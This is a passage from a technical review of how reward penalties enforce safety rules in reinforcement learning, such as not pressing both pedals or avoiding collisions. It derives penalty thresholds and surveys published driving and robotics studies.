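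If *p*_max is 25 per cent and the largest violation of the two-pedal rule so far was full pressure on both pedals, pressing both to a tenth of full pressure would give a δ of about 0.02. A single such step would reduce all later reward by 2 per cent. If the policy did this for 100 steps in a row, only 13 per cent of the later reward would remain.

The researchers stress that soft limits are not guarantees, because a policy will keep exceeding one if the gain outweighs the expected loss. In simulation, their robot spent as little as a tenth as much time beyond its soft limits as a robot trained without limits, and it never exceeded a hard limit.

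### How terminations weaken other penalties

The method has a side effect that the lunar-robot researchers worked out and corrected. Suppose the reward for a step consists of a task reward *r*⁺ minus an ordinary penalty λψ, where ψ is something like the power that the robot's joints consume and λ is the weight. When the robot exceeds a limit, the method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ:

$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi$$

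The penalty for power shrinks along with the task reward. With δ at 0.25 it loses a quarter of its weight, and with δ at 1 it vanishes. The penalty weakens when it is needed most, because joints consume the most power when they move fast and push hard, and the limits restrict those motions.

Weakening the penalty makes a violation worthwhile only when the current step and those after it are together worth less than zero. If a step earns 1 and the power penalty is 0.4, the total is 0.6, and a δ of 0.25 reduces it to 0.45, so the robot still loses by violating the rule. But if the penalty is 1.4, the total is −0.4, and the same δ raises it to −0.3. With a hard limit, the robot would avoid the loss entirely.

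The solution is to rewrite each penalty as a reward for good behaviour. Instead of subtracting λψ, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues add a term proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is half of the joints' nominal peak power. This term is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 at half the peak and 0.14 at the peak. They treat sudden changes in the commands the same way, and rescale their stability measure to run from 0 to 1. Since no term can be negative, multiplying by 1 − δ can only reduce the reward. Goto and colleagues' agent put off finishing its task, but this robot has no reason to do so because it has to reach a position and hold it until a ten-second episode ends.

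The same problem would arise in a car with a hard limit on speed and an ordinary penalty for pressing both pedals. In any step where the car was speeding, pressing both pedals would add no further penalty. To apply the correction, the designer would add *k* in every step where the car obeys the two-pedal rule, instead of subtracting *k* in every step where it breaks the rule.

### Safety terms in published driving agents

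The most common safety term is a penalty for collisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator, lists it among the most frequent reward terms, along with speed and distance from the lane centre. A collision is also a common reason to end an episode.

The simplest collision penalty is a fixed amount. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some researchers therefore scale the penalty with speed, or with who or what the car hit. Others also penalize danger before a crash, usually when the time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes course) falls below a limit. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using both a collision penalty and a continuous measure of risk.

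Traffic rules get less attention. None of the papers in the 2024 review strictly enforced speed limits; they penalised speeding in proportion to the excess. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) treat rules more firmly in their own reward. If the car breaks a traffic rule, it receives a fixed penalty of 1 and the episode continues. If it collides or leaves the road, the episode ends and a separate penalty replaces all other reward terms for that step. Together with a new measure of risk, this reward reduced collisions at simulated junctions by 21 per cent on average compared with other rewards.

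Adding reward terms does not necessarily produce a better driver. The planner in *CaRL* (2025) trained on a simple reward and clearly outperformed agents with more complex rewards on a CARLA benchmark. But it learned from 300 million samples, and *CaRL* attributes the effectiveness of larger training batches to the simple reward, so the effect of the reward is hard to separate from that of scale.

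No published driving agent appears to penalise pressing both pedals, so there are no measurements of how well any of the three penalty shapes would enforce this rule. None of the reward terms defined in the CARLA review covers it. The review lists only five papers whose policies output separate throttle and brake commands, compared with 14 that use a single signed value, though another 18 do not state their ranges. Racing agents mostly use a single value too. *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) explains that its combined signal encodes the rule, and *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving* (2020) merges the pedals on the assumption that nobody accelerates and brakes at once. The "pedals" term in Subosits and colleagues' reward penalises abrupt changes in the single throttle and brake signal, not pressing both pedals.

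The closest published case is *Formula RL*, whose agent has separate outputs for the brake and throttle. The researchers wanted these to be mutually exclusive and built this into the exploration noise. From time to time, the program added strong noise to the brake and lowered the throttle in the same step, so the agent gained less experience of pressing both. The reward depended on speed, direction, distance from the racing line and damage to the car, and included no penalty for using the brake and throttle together.

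## How large the penalty must be

The threshold penalty for a rule, *p*\*, depends on how much a policy could gain by breaking the rule. That gain may include rewards long after the violation, so a penalty that looks large compared with the reward for a single step can still be too small. Let *p* be the amount subtracted for each violation (`k` in the code above). For a rule about the current action, a few lines of algebra give a sufficient *p*. For a rule about situations, such as a ban on collisions, a sufficient *p* also depends on how long a failure takes to occur and how random the world is.

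### Rules about the current action

Suppose that the task reward for each step always lies between R_min and R_max, and that the robot can always comply. A policy that breaks the rule now pays *p*, and the best it can hope for is the highest reward in this step and every later one. Its return is at most

$$R_{\max} + \gamma R_{\max} + \gamma^2 R_{\max} + \dots - p = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - p$$

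A policy that complies now and ever after receives at least R_min in each step, so its return is at least R_min/(1 − γ). Breaking the rule is therefore always the worse choice if

$$p > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, any penalty above 100 is enough. The reward range must cover everything else in the reward, including other penalties. If an episode can end early, the range must also include zero, because the robot receives no reward after the episode ends.

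This bound requires no knowledge of the car or the traffic, since it compares the best conceivable outcome of a violation with the worst conceivable outcome of compliance. For the same reason it is usually much too high. Take a racing car that can press both pedals in one corner. Suppose this raises the reward by 0.2 in that step, and the car comes out of the corner in a better position, which is worth another 0.05 in every later step. With γ at 0.99, the total gain is

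$$0.2 + 0.05\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 0.2 + 0.99 \cdot 5 = 5.15$$

A penalty above 5.15 removes the incentive to violate the rule. A penalty of 1 is too small, even though it is five times the immediate gain, because the policy still gains 4.15 overall. The penalty needed depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The same violation gains only 0.65 when γ is 0.9 and 50.15 when γ is 0.999.

The threshold can also be close to zero. In the simulated car whose acceleration is 4*u* − 8*v*, every forbidden command has a permitted substitute that produces the same motion. If the reward depends only on motion, any positive penalty makes the violation suboptimal. The front-wheel-drive racing car that might use its throttle to shift the brake balance has no such substitute, so the penalty has to exceed the advantage of breaking the rule.

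When the penalty is graded, the bound applies to the penalty for the lightest violation. Suppose the penalty is *k* times the smaller of the two commands and the tolerance is 0.02. A violation just above the tolerance then adds a penalty of only about 0.02*k*, so *k* must be at least 5,000 to guarantee a penalty above 100. If the penalty is *k* times the product of the two commands instead, *k* must be at least 250,000.

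A penalty above the general bound also gives the rule priority over everything else in the reward. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −50 and the other rewards lie between 0 and 1. R_min is then −50 and the bound is 5,100. With a penalty above that, an optimal policy would crash rather than break the rule. This hardly matters for the two-pedal rule, because a car brakes best with the accelerator released. But for a rule against crossing a solid line, a designer may well want the car to cross the line to avoid a crash. The penalty for crossing must then be smaller than the penalty for a collision, and the policy will cross the line whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

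### Policies that fall slightly short of the optimum

The threshold doesn't directly apply to a policy that is good but suboptimal, but it does limit how often such a policy can break the rule. Suppose a policy's average return, including penalties, is ε below the optimum. Let J be its average task return without penalties, and let N be its average number of violations, discounted like the rewards so that a violation at step *t* counts as γ^t. The policy's penalized return is then J − *p*N.

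If *p* is above the threshold, the optimum is the return of the best policy that obeys the rule, J_safe. The policy is within ε of it, so

$$J - pN \ge J_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon$$

At the threshold itself, no policy can do better than J_safe, which means that J − *p*\*N ≤ J_safe. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

$$N \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p - p^*}$$

In the racing example, *p*\* is 5.15. With a penalty of 10.15 and a shortfall of 0.5, N can be at most 0.1. The policy might press both pedals in the first step of one drive in ten. Because the count is discounted, it might instead obey the rule for 687 steps, or about 69 seconds at ten decisions a second, and then press both pedals in every later step. Those later violations together count for less than 0.1.

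A larger penalty lowers the limit on N. With *p* at 100 and the same shortfall, N can be at most about 0.005. The limit reaches zero only if the policy is exactly optimal, and a larger penalty may make it harder for training to get equally close to the optimum. The designer also cannot calculate the limit for a real driving task, because nobody knows the optimal return, and therefore ε.

### Failures that arrive later

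If the car first brakes 15 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid a crash, but the penalty arrives only at impact. Until then the car may keep collecting rewards, and discounting shrinks the penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when a penalty for failure is enough despite this delay.

Massiani and colleagues start from the *viability kernel*, the set of all situations from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. A car that is moving at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop is inside the kernel when it is 30 metres from a wall, but outside it at 15 metres. Outside the kernel, the robot will fail whatever it does, and they assume that it fails within some fixed number of steps T. The car satisfies this assumption because full braking would stop it in 2.5 seconds, so if it is too close to stop in time, it hits the wall before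 then, within 125 steps at fifty decisions a second.

A bound follows in the same way as before. An action that takes the robot out of the kernel leads to a penalty after at most T steps, which lowers the return by at least *p*γ^T. The rest of the return is at most R_max/(1 − γ). Staying inside the kernel is worth at least R_min/(1 − γ). Leaving is therefore suboptimal if

$$p > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

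This is the action-level bound multiplied by γ to the power −T. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a failure that can take 50 steps to arrive, the numbers are:

| Discount factor γ | Action-level bound | Factor for a 50-step delay | State-level bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.7 | 165 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1,051 |

A short-sighted policy (low γ) needs a huge penalty because a failure 50 steps away is discounted heavily. The penalty must also be large for a far-sighted policy (high γ), since the gains from a violation can add up for longer. For the car in front of the wall, where the delay can reach 125 steps, offsetting the discounting over that delay means multiplying the penalty by about 3.5 at γ = 0.99 and by more than 500,000 at γ = 0.9.

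Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove an equivalent result. In their version, a failed robot stays where it is and pays a charge C in every later step, and the condition is

$$C > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - R_{\max}$$

where H is the longest time to failure. The last term appears because the failed robot also loses the rewards it could otherwise have earned. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and failure is immediate, any C above zero is enough, which is why ending the episode can work as a penalty on its own.

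Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a training program and tested it on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward and failed if they fell over or, in one case, if the head touched the ground. The program learned a model of each robot's motion, used it to predict ten steps ahead, and recalculated the penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards recorded so far. Its policies performed as well as or better than those of several established safety methods, with a fraction of the violations during training. When the researchers set C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

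### How the task reward changes the threshold

Massiani and colleagues go further than a worst-case bound. They show that above a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from anywhere in the viability kernel, and is also the best of all the policies that do so. Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal. Their formula for a sufficient penalty is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

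R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel, so the first term in the brackets is the most that a robot can still collect once failure is unavoidable. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable situation in the kernel. The penalty must therefore be larger if rewards are high where failure is unavoidable or low where the robot is safe.

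In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and perversely earns 1 per unit of time while it falls off the edge. If the fall takes one unit of time and crossing the shelf takes five, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 when the robot discounts rewards on a time scale of one unit. On a time scale of 0.2, the threshold is about 59, because the penalty at landing is heavily discounted. On a time scale of 10, it is about 5.4, slightly higher than on a time scale of one, because the losses from crossing the shelf are discounted less.

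Another example resembles a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues changed only the task reward, keeping the physics and the discount factor of 0.6 the same. When the satellite earned a reward only for reaching its stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned 1 per step for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn this reward while passing through at a speed from which it could no longer recover. A third version subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use. The necessary penalty was then 136, because recovering could reduce the satellite's total reward more than failing would.

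A reward for speed creates the first of these problems in a car, because it also rewards speeds at which the car cannot stop in time. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest of several connected failures. In the wall example, the designer could penalize the car as soon as its stopping distance exceeds its distance from the wall. The delay T then falls almost to zero, and the factor γ^−T falls almost to 1. But the program must calculate the stopping distance, whereas a penalty for the impact only requires it to detect a crash.

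The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The researchers expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if the robot can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If no policy can rule out failure, they expect a penalty to lead to worse policies. The theorem also covers exact optimal policies, and the researchers leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for policies represented by neural networks.

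### Rules that permit a small risk

A designer might allow failure with a small probability instead of forbidding it outright. Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show why a fixed penalty works poorly for this. The robot can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the permitted discounted risk is 0.01. If the robot takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted reward and discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best permitted policy therefore takes the risky action one time in ten.

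With a penalty *p* for the failure, the robot's return becomes

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1p)$$

No value of *p* makes the policy the designer wanted the only optimal one. If *p* is below 10, the expression in brackets is positive and the optimal policy always takes the risky action, while above 10 it never does. At 10, the return is zero for every θ, so a policy that fails every time scores the same as one that fails one time in ten.

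The robot breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts, however often that happens, and otherwise obeys it. In a more complex task, a moderate penalty would probably stop the violations that gain the least and leave the others, so the overall violation rate might well be small. But the designer could not calculate that rate from the penalty without solving the task first. One response to this problem is to use algorithms that measure the violations and adjust the penalty as they run.

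### Estimating the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that works when the world is partly random. They consider tasks without discounting in which every attempt ends, either safely or in failure. A safe policy, in their definition, is one that makes the probability of failure as low as possible, which need not be zero. The reward for a failure should then lie below

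$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

and also below R_min. D is the *diameter* of the task, the longest time that an attempt can take on average. C here is not a charge but the *controllability*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. In a deterministic task C is 1. As chance takes over, C approaches 0 and the necessary penalty grows without limit. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and an attempt can take 20 steps, the penalty has to exceed 22 when C is 1, and 44 when C is 0.5.

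Their simplest example is a chain of four states. Every step gives a reward of −1, the safe goal is two steps away, and the unsafe state is next to the start. Without a special penalty for the unsafe state, the optimal policy goes straight there because it collects fewer negative rewards that way. In the deterministic version, a penalty above 2 makes the optimal policy go to the safe goal instead.

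Nangue Tasse and colleagues overstate their result when they also claim that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, whatever the task reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, and no point on the map is more than five steps from the goal, but a wandering route could take 20. The formula gives a penalty of 20, although any penalty above 5 would keep an optimal robot out of danger. The formula is better understood as giving a sufficient penalty, like the other bounds.

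D and C are hard to measure because both depend on every possible policy. The training program instead records the lowest and highest returns that the learning algorithm has predicted so far, and replaces the reward for a failure with the lowest minus the highest. This treats C as 1. The researchers argue that in a random world the penalty will keep growing anyway, because each accidental failure lowers the predictions.

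The first test of the estimated penalty used a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava, where a quarter of the robot's moves were replaced by random ones. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It grew as the moves became more random, but failures still became more common because the robot started right beside the lava.

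A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles. A collision ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The researchers compared a standard learning algorithm, the same algorithm with their estimated penalty, and two algorithms that keep a separate count of collisions and try to hold it at zero. Over ten runs each, the robot with the estimated penalty collided far less often than the other three, which had all learned fast but risky routes. It also earned less reward, because robots were rewarded for moving towards the goal and this one took wide detours.

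The method covers only failures that end the attempt, so it could not be applied unchanged to the two-pedal rule, where the car keeps driving after a violation.

### Collision penalties in published driving rewards

Few designers of driving agents seem to have calculated a threshold. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in ten papers in detail. They tested the rewards by comparing the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The comparison was possible for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, which the researchers say should not be held to real-world standards.

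The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, a car that speeds up to 60 km/h, moves entirely into the wrong lane and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501. A parked car earns nothing, so the deduction for the crash would have to exceed 501 just to make staying parked the better choice.

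For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*, the rate of crashes at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. One of these rewards was for crossing a junction. It gives 1 for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Under the researchers' assumptions, a successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. If *q* is the probability of success, the indifference point satisfies

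$$-1 = 0.8\,q - 10.1\,(1 - q)$$

which gives *q* = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its penalty for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle grows with the square of the speed and is about 2,300 at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. Even with this penalty, a car that collides once every 1.02 kilometres scores higher by driving than by not driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

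At the indifference point, the penalty for one crash roughly equals the total gain over staying parked from all the successful drives between two crashes. For the junction, that gain is 1.8 per crossing. The drunk teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres between crashes, or 100,000 crossings, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies a teenager's risk of crashing by 37, so holding the policy to a sober teenager's standard would require a penalty of more than 6 million.

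These figures ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. They also describe only the reward, and a trained policy can be much safer than its reward requires. In the 2025 self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues, a car that collided once and then arrived would still earn 0.25, more than one that never moved. Their reward fails the test, yet collisions were rare. Avoiding a collision still raises the return if the car can reach its goal without one. The collision penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict, such as when a car must decide whether to squeeze through a narrow gap.

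A collision penalty can be too large. Driving in real traffic always carries some risk, so if the penalty is large enough, the optimal policy is to stay parked. Even with a suitable penalty, a policy that crashes constantly early in training may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training.

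### When no penalty is large enough

When outcomes are random, a designer who does not know how small the probability of a crash can be cannot choose a penalty *p* that is sure to be large enough. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 0.2 in reward and causes a crash with probability one in a million. The expected penalty is *p*/1,000,000, so *p* must exceed 200,000 to make the manoeuvre suboptimal. If the probability is one in a billion, *p* must exceed 200 million.

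Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result. Without knowing the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations, one cannot in general translate a rule into a discounted reward and guarantee that every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the best possible chance of satisfying the rule. Their written proof concerns rules of the form "eventually reach the goal". For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the robot's whole history, they choose the probabilities so that one action probably reaches the goal at once but might miss it forever, while another is certain to reach it but takes very long. Discounting then favours the fast action, although the slow one satisfies the rule more reliably.

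They note that the proof carries over easily to rules of the form "never enter an unsafe situation". To see why, suppose a robot has to choose between two routes. The first has a 1 per cent chance of causing an immediate crash and is otherwise safe forever. The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash at every step, so a crash is eventually certain. With γ at 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.01*p* on the first route and 0.001*p* on the second. The optimal policy therefore takes the second route however large *p* is, even though the first has a 99 per cent chance of never causing a crash. At ten decisions a second, the crash on the second route would come after a little under three hours on average.

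Without discounting, the translation is possible. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every step until the robot breaks the rule, and 0 for every step afterwards. They maximise the long-run average reward, which equals the probability that the robot never breaks the rule. But under this objective, a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse which policy is best. Suppose one of two manoeuvres is perfectly safe and the other fails once in a million attempts. A robot that will repeat its choice forever should take the safe one. But if it tries the dangerous one 10,000 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will see no failure. Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal probability of permanent safety if the number of trials must be fixed in advance without knowing the probabilities.

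None of this contradicts the finite thresholds. Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and a known limit on the time to failure, while Alur and colleagues allow random dynamics and set no limit on how rare or late a failure can be. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula covers random dynamics, but it contains the diameter and the controllability, which depend on probabilities that Alur and colleagues treat as unknown. Thomas and colleagues also sketch a threshold for random dynamics but do not test it. Their threshold requires doomed actions to be clearly riskier than permitted ones and to lead to failure with a known probability within a known time.

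The two-pedal rule avoids the difficulty because no chance event in traffic can cause, delay or prevent a violation. The bound (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) therefore holds whatever the probabilities are, and the designer can calculate it before training.

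## Why training can break the rule despite a large penalty

Above the threshold penalty, every violation is a mistake, because some permitted action would have earned a higher return. But training doesn't remove all mistakes. The policy starts with no knowledge of the rule, explores by acting partly at random, and learns from a limited range of situations. A policy that falls only slightly short of the optimum can still break the rule occasionally, and raising the penalty makes some of these problems worse.

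### Learning from violations

A learning algorithm that relies on a penalty learns from rewards and has no access to the rule itself. It makes pressing both pedals less likely only after the policy has pressed both and received less reward for it, so the method involves violations during training, which are harmless in a simulator but not in a real car. If a pedal counts as released up to a tolerance of 0.05, a policy that picks commands at random breaks the two-pedal rule in about 90 per cent of steps.

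*SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains legged robots, aims to make falls as rare as possible rather than prevent them all, because an algorithm cannot guarantee safety during training without prior knowledge of how the robot moves. Even methods built around an explicit safety limit generally do not guarantee that the robot stays within it while learning, according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper develops a method that keeps the robot within the limit during training with high probability, and uses it to train policies for a humanoid and a small drone. However, the limit applies to the average total of a safety cost, so single violations remain possible. The two-pedal rule is easier to enforce during training, because a program can recognise a forbidden command before the car executes it.

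Learning from violations also slows as the policy improves. If the policy presses both pedals once in 100,000 steps and each update uses 10,000 steps, about nine updates in ten contain no violation. Those updates still change the weights to improve the driving, which may make the violation slightly more likely again.

### Exploration noise

Suppose the network outputs a mean brake command *m*, and the training program adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The accelerator is well down, so the policy breaks the rule whenever the brake command exceeds 0.05. The probability of this is

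$$P(\text{violation}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.05 - m}{0.1}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With *m* at 0, the noise only has to exceed half a standard deviation, which it does in about 31 per cent of samples. To bring the rate down to one in a million, the mean has to fall to about −0.43:

| Mean brake command | Violations with noise | Violations without noise |
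|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 54% | every step |
| 0.04 | 46% | none |
| 0 | 31% | none |
| −0.1 | 6.7% | none |
| −0.2 | 0.6% | none |
| −0.43 | about one in a million | none |

The program turns negative commands into zero, so a mean of −0.43 keeps the brake released. But training may never push the mean that far. With a penalty of 10, the expected loss per step falls from 3.1 at a mean of 0 to 0.06 at −0.2 and 0.002 at −0.3, and other rewards can easily outweigh a loss that small. If the network's output function keeps the mean between 0 and 1, the rate of violations cannot fall below 31 per cent until the noise shrinks. With the mean at 0, a rate of one in a million requires a standard deviation of about 0.01.

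Designers often switch the noise off at deployment and use the mean directly. A policy with a mean brake command of 0 then obeys the rule in this situation, although it broke the rule in almost a third of its training steps. Switching the noise off can also increase violations. Policies with means of 0.04 and 0.06 have similar violation rates during training, so they receive similar penalties, but without noise the policy at 0.04 never breaks the rule and the one at 0.06 always does. Designers therefore have to count violations at the noise setting the car will use.

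### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms also reward the policy for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring. This method, called *entropy regularisation*, adds the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are, to the reward after multiplying it by a weight α called the *temperature*. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier theory of threshold penalties to this method. With entropy regularisation, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the return that follows the action, including future entropy. An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability and no finite penalty removes violations completely.

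For example, suppose a policy chooses between a permitted action and a forbidden one that is worth Δ less after the penalty. It picks the forbidden action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\alpha}}$$

Reducing this to one in a million requires Δ to be about 13.8 times the temperature. With pedals, forbidden commands also outnumber permitted ones by about nine to one. If all permitted commands were equally good and all forbidden ones equally bad, Δ would have to be about 16 times the temperature.

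A designer can remove the randomness after training by using the policy's *mode*, which always takes the most probable action. Massiani and colleagues prove that if the penalty is above a finite threshold, the mode never fails from any situation where failure is avoidable. The proof covers the optimal policy in a deterministic world with finitely many situations and actions. The necessary penalty grows with the temperature, and in their test on a small grid with a cliff, a high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty. They also warn that a very large penalty can make training numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the returns.

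Randomness can also make a policy safer. In one experiment, a simulated pendulum earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor could not hold it up, and received a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and withstood stronger disturbances when they always took their most likely action. Higher temperatures also made a one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for falling more robust, but some of its high-temperature policies learned to stand still instead of hopping.

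### Robots that stand still

Robots commonly respond to heavy penalties by standing still. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) penalised joint torque and joint speed. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalty was low and stood still when it was high. Standing still was a *local optimum*, meaning that any small change in behaviour lowered the return, although a very different behaviour would have raised it.

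The same could happen with the two-pedal rule. Suppose driving gives a reward of 1 per step, the penalty is 10 and the mean brake command is 0. Noise then leads to an average penalty of 3.1 per step, so the net reward is −2.1 for driving and 0 for staying parked. The policy can improve by lowering the mean of either pedal. If it lowers the accelerator's mean to −0.43, noise will push the accelerator past the tolerance only once in a million steps. The policy will then rarely drive, so it is unlikely to learn that driving with the brake released gives a higher reward.

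As with collision penalties, one remedy is to phase the penalty in. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the reward

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{vel}} - k_c\, r_{\text{pen}}$$

where r_vel rewards the robot for moving at the commanded velocity, r_pen is the sum of the penalties and k_c rises from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to walk in any way it can, and then to walk well. For a safety rule this has a drawback, because the policy may come to rely on the violation before the penalty takes effect. A racing policy could learn to take corners with both pedals down and then have to relearn them.

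Large penalties do less harm if the reward for the task stays strong. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents, not robots, on system administration and customer service tasks. When they removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. With both, the agents completed most tasks and almost never broke the rules. But the full method also included a small reward for each compliant action and some scripted examples of compliance. Without these, the results varied widely between runs.

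### An experiment with penalties and masks

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) measures how the size of a penalty affects learning in a simple strategy game. The agent earns a reward of 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it back to base. In each of up to 200 steps, it chooses a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares contain a unit it can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 by 4 map, but only 0.35 per cent on a 24 by 24 map.

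The researchers subtracted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action and compared the results with an action mask, which removes invalid squares before the agent chooses. Each agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and they repeated each setting with four random seeds. The average returns at the end of training were:

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
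| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, while agents with a penalty of 1 chose no invalid squares but also harvested nothing. On the larger maps, training failed with every penalty and also without one, probably mainly because so few choices were valid. Agents with a mask earned their first reward within about 400 steps, compared with 2,000 to 17,000 steps for the others. Even with a penalty of 1, agents on the largest map still chose an invalid square about 50 times per game.

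Agents trained with the mask never had to learn which squares were valid. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the agents chose invalid squares between 64 and 165 times per game, depending on the map.

A random pedal command obeys the two-pedal rule about 10 per cent of the time, close to the figure for the smallest map. But obeying should be easier to learn with pedals, because the policy can reduce the brake command gradually and a graded penalty shrinks with each reduction. On the map, choosing an invalid square doesn't show the policy where the valid ones are.

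### A penalty that cars escaped

A penalty can also fail because the condition that triggers it does not match the rule. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained simulated cars to follow a passenger's request to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. Once a second, the car could change its speed by up to 3 metres per second. The reward subtracted 10 for breaking a traffic rule and 50 for a collision, and added 2 for stopping correctly at a red light or pedestrian crossing.

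In an early version, the cars received a penalty if they failed to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or crossing, and they learned to stop too early. When the researchers shortened the distance, the cars escaped the penalty and learned to break the rule. The paper does not explain how, but the timing of the decisions may have played a part. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 14 metres between decisions, so it could pass through a 10-metre zone between checks, and then a penalty of any size would have no effect.

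Braoui and colleagues solved the problem by placing an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian was present. This let the car use what it had learned about following other vehicles, and it stopped in the right place. The final policies for fast and comfortable driving each completed 25 test runs without a collision. This is encouraging, but a policy that crashed in one run out of ten would still have about a 7 per cent chance of completing 25 runs without a collision.

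### Rare events and noisy estimates

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a penalty large enough to prevent rare accidents makes the return too noisy to learn from.

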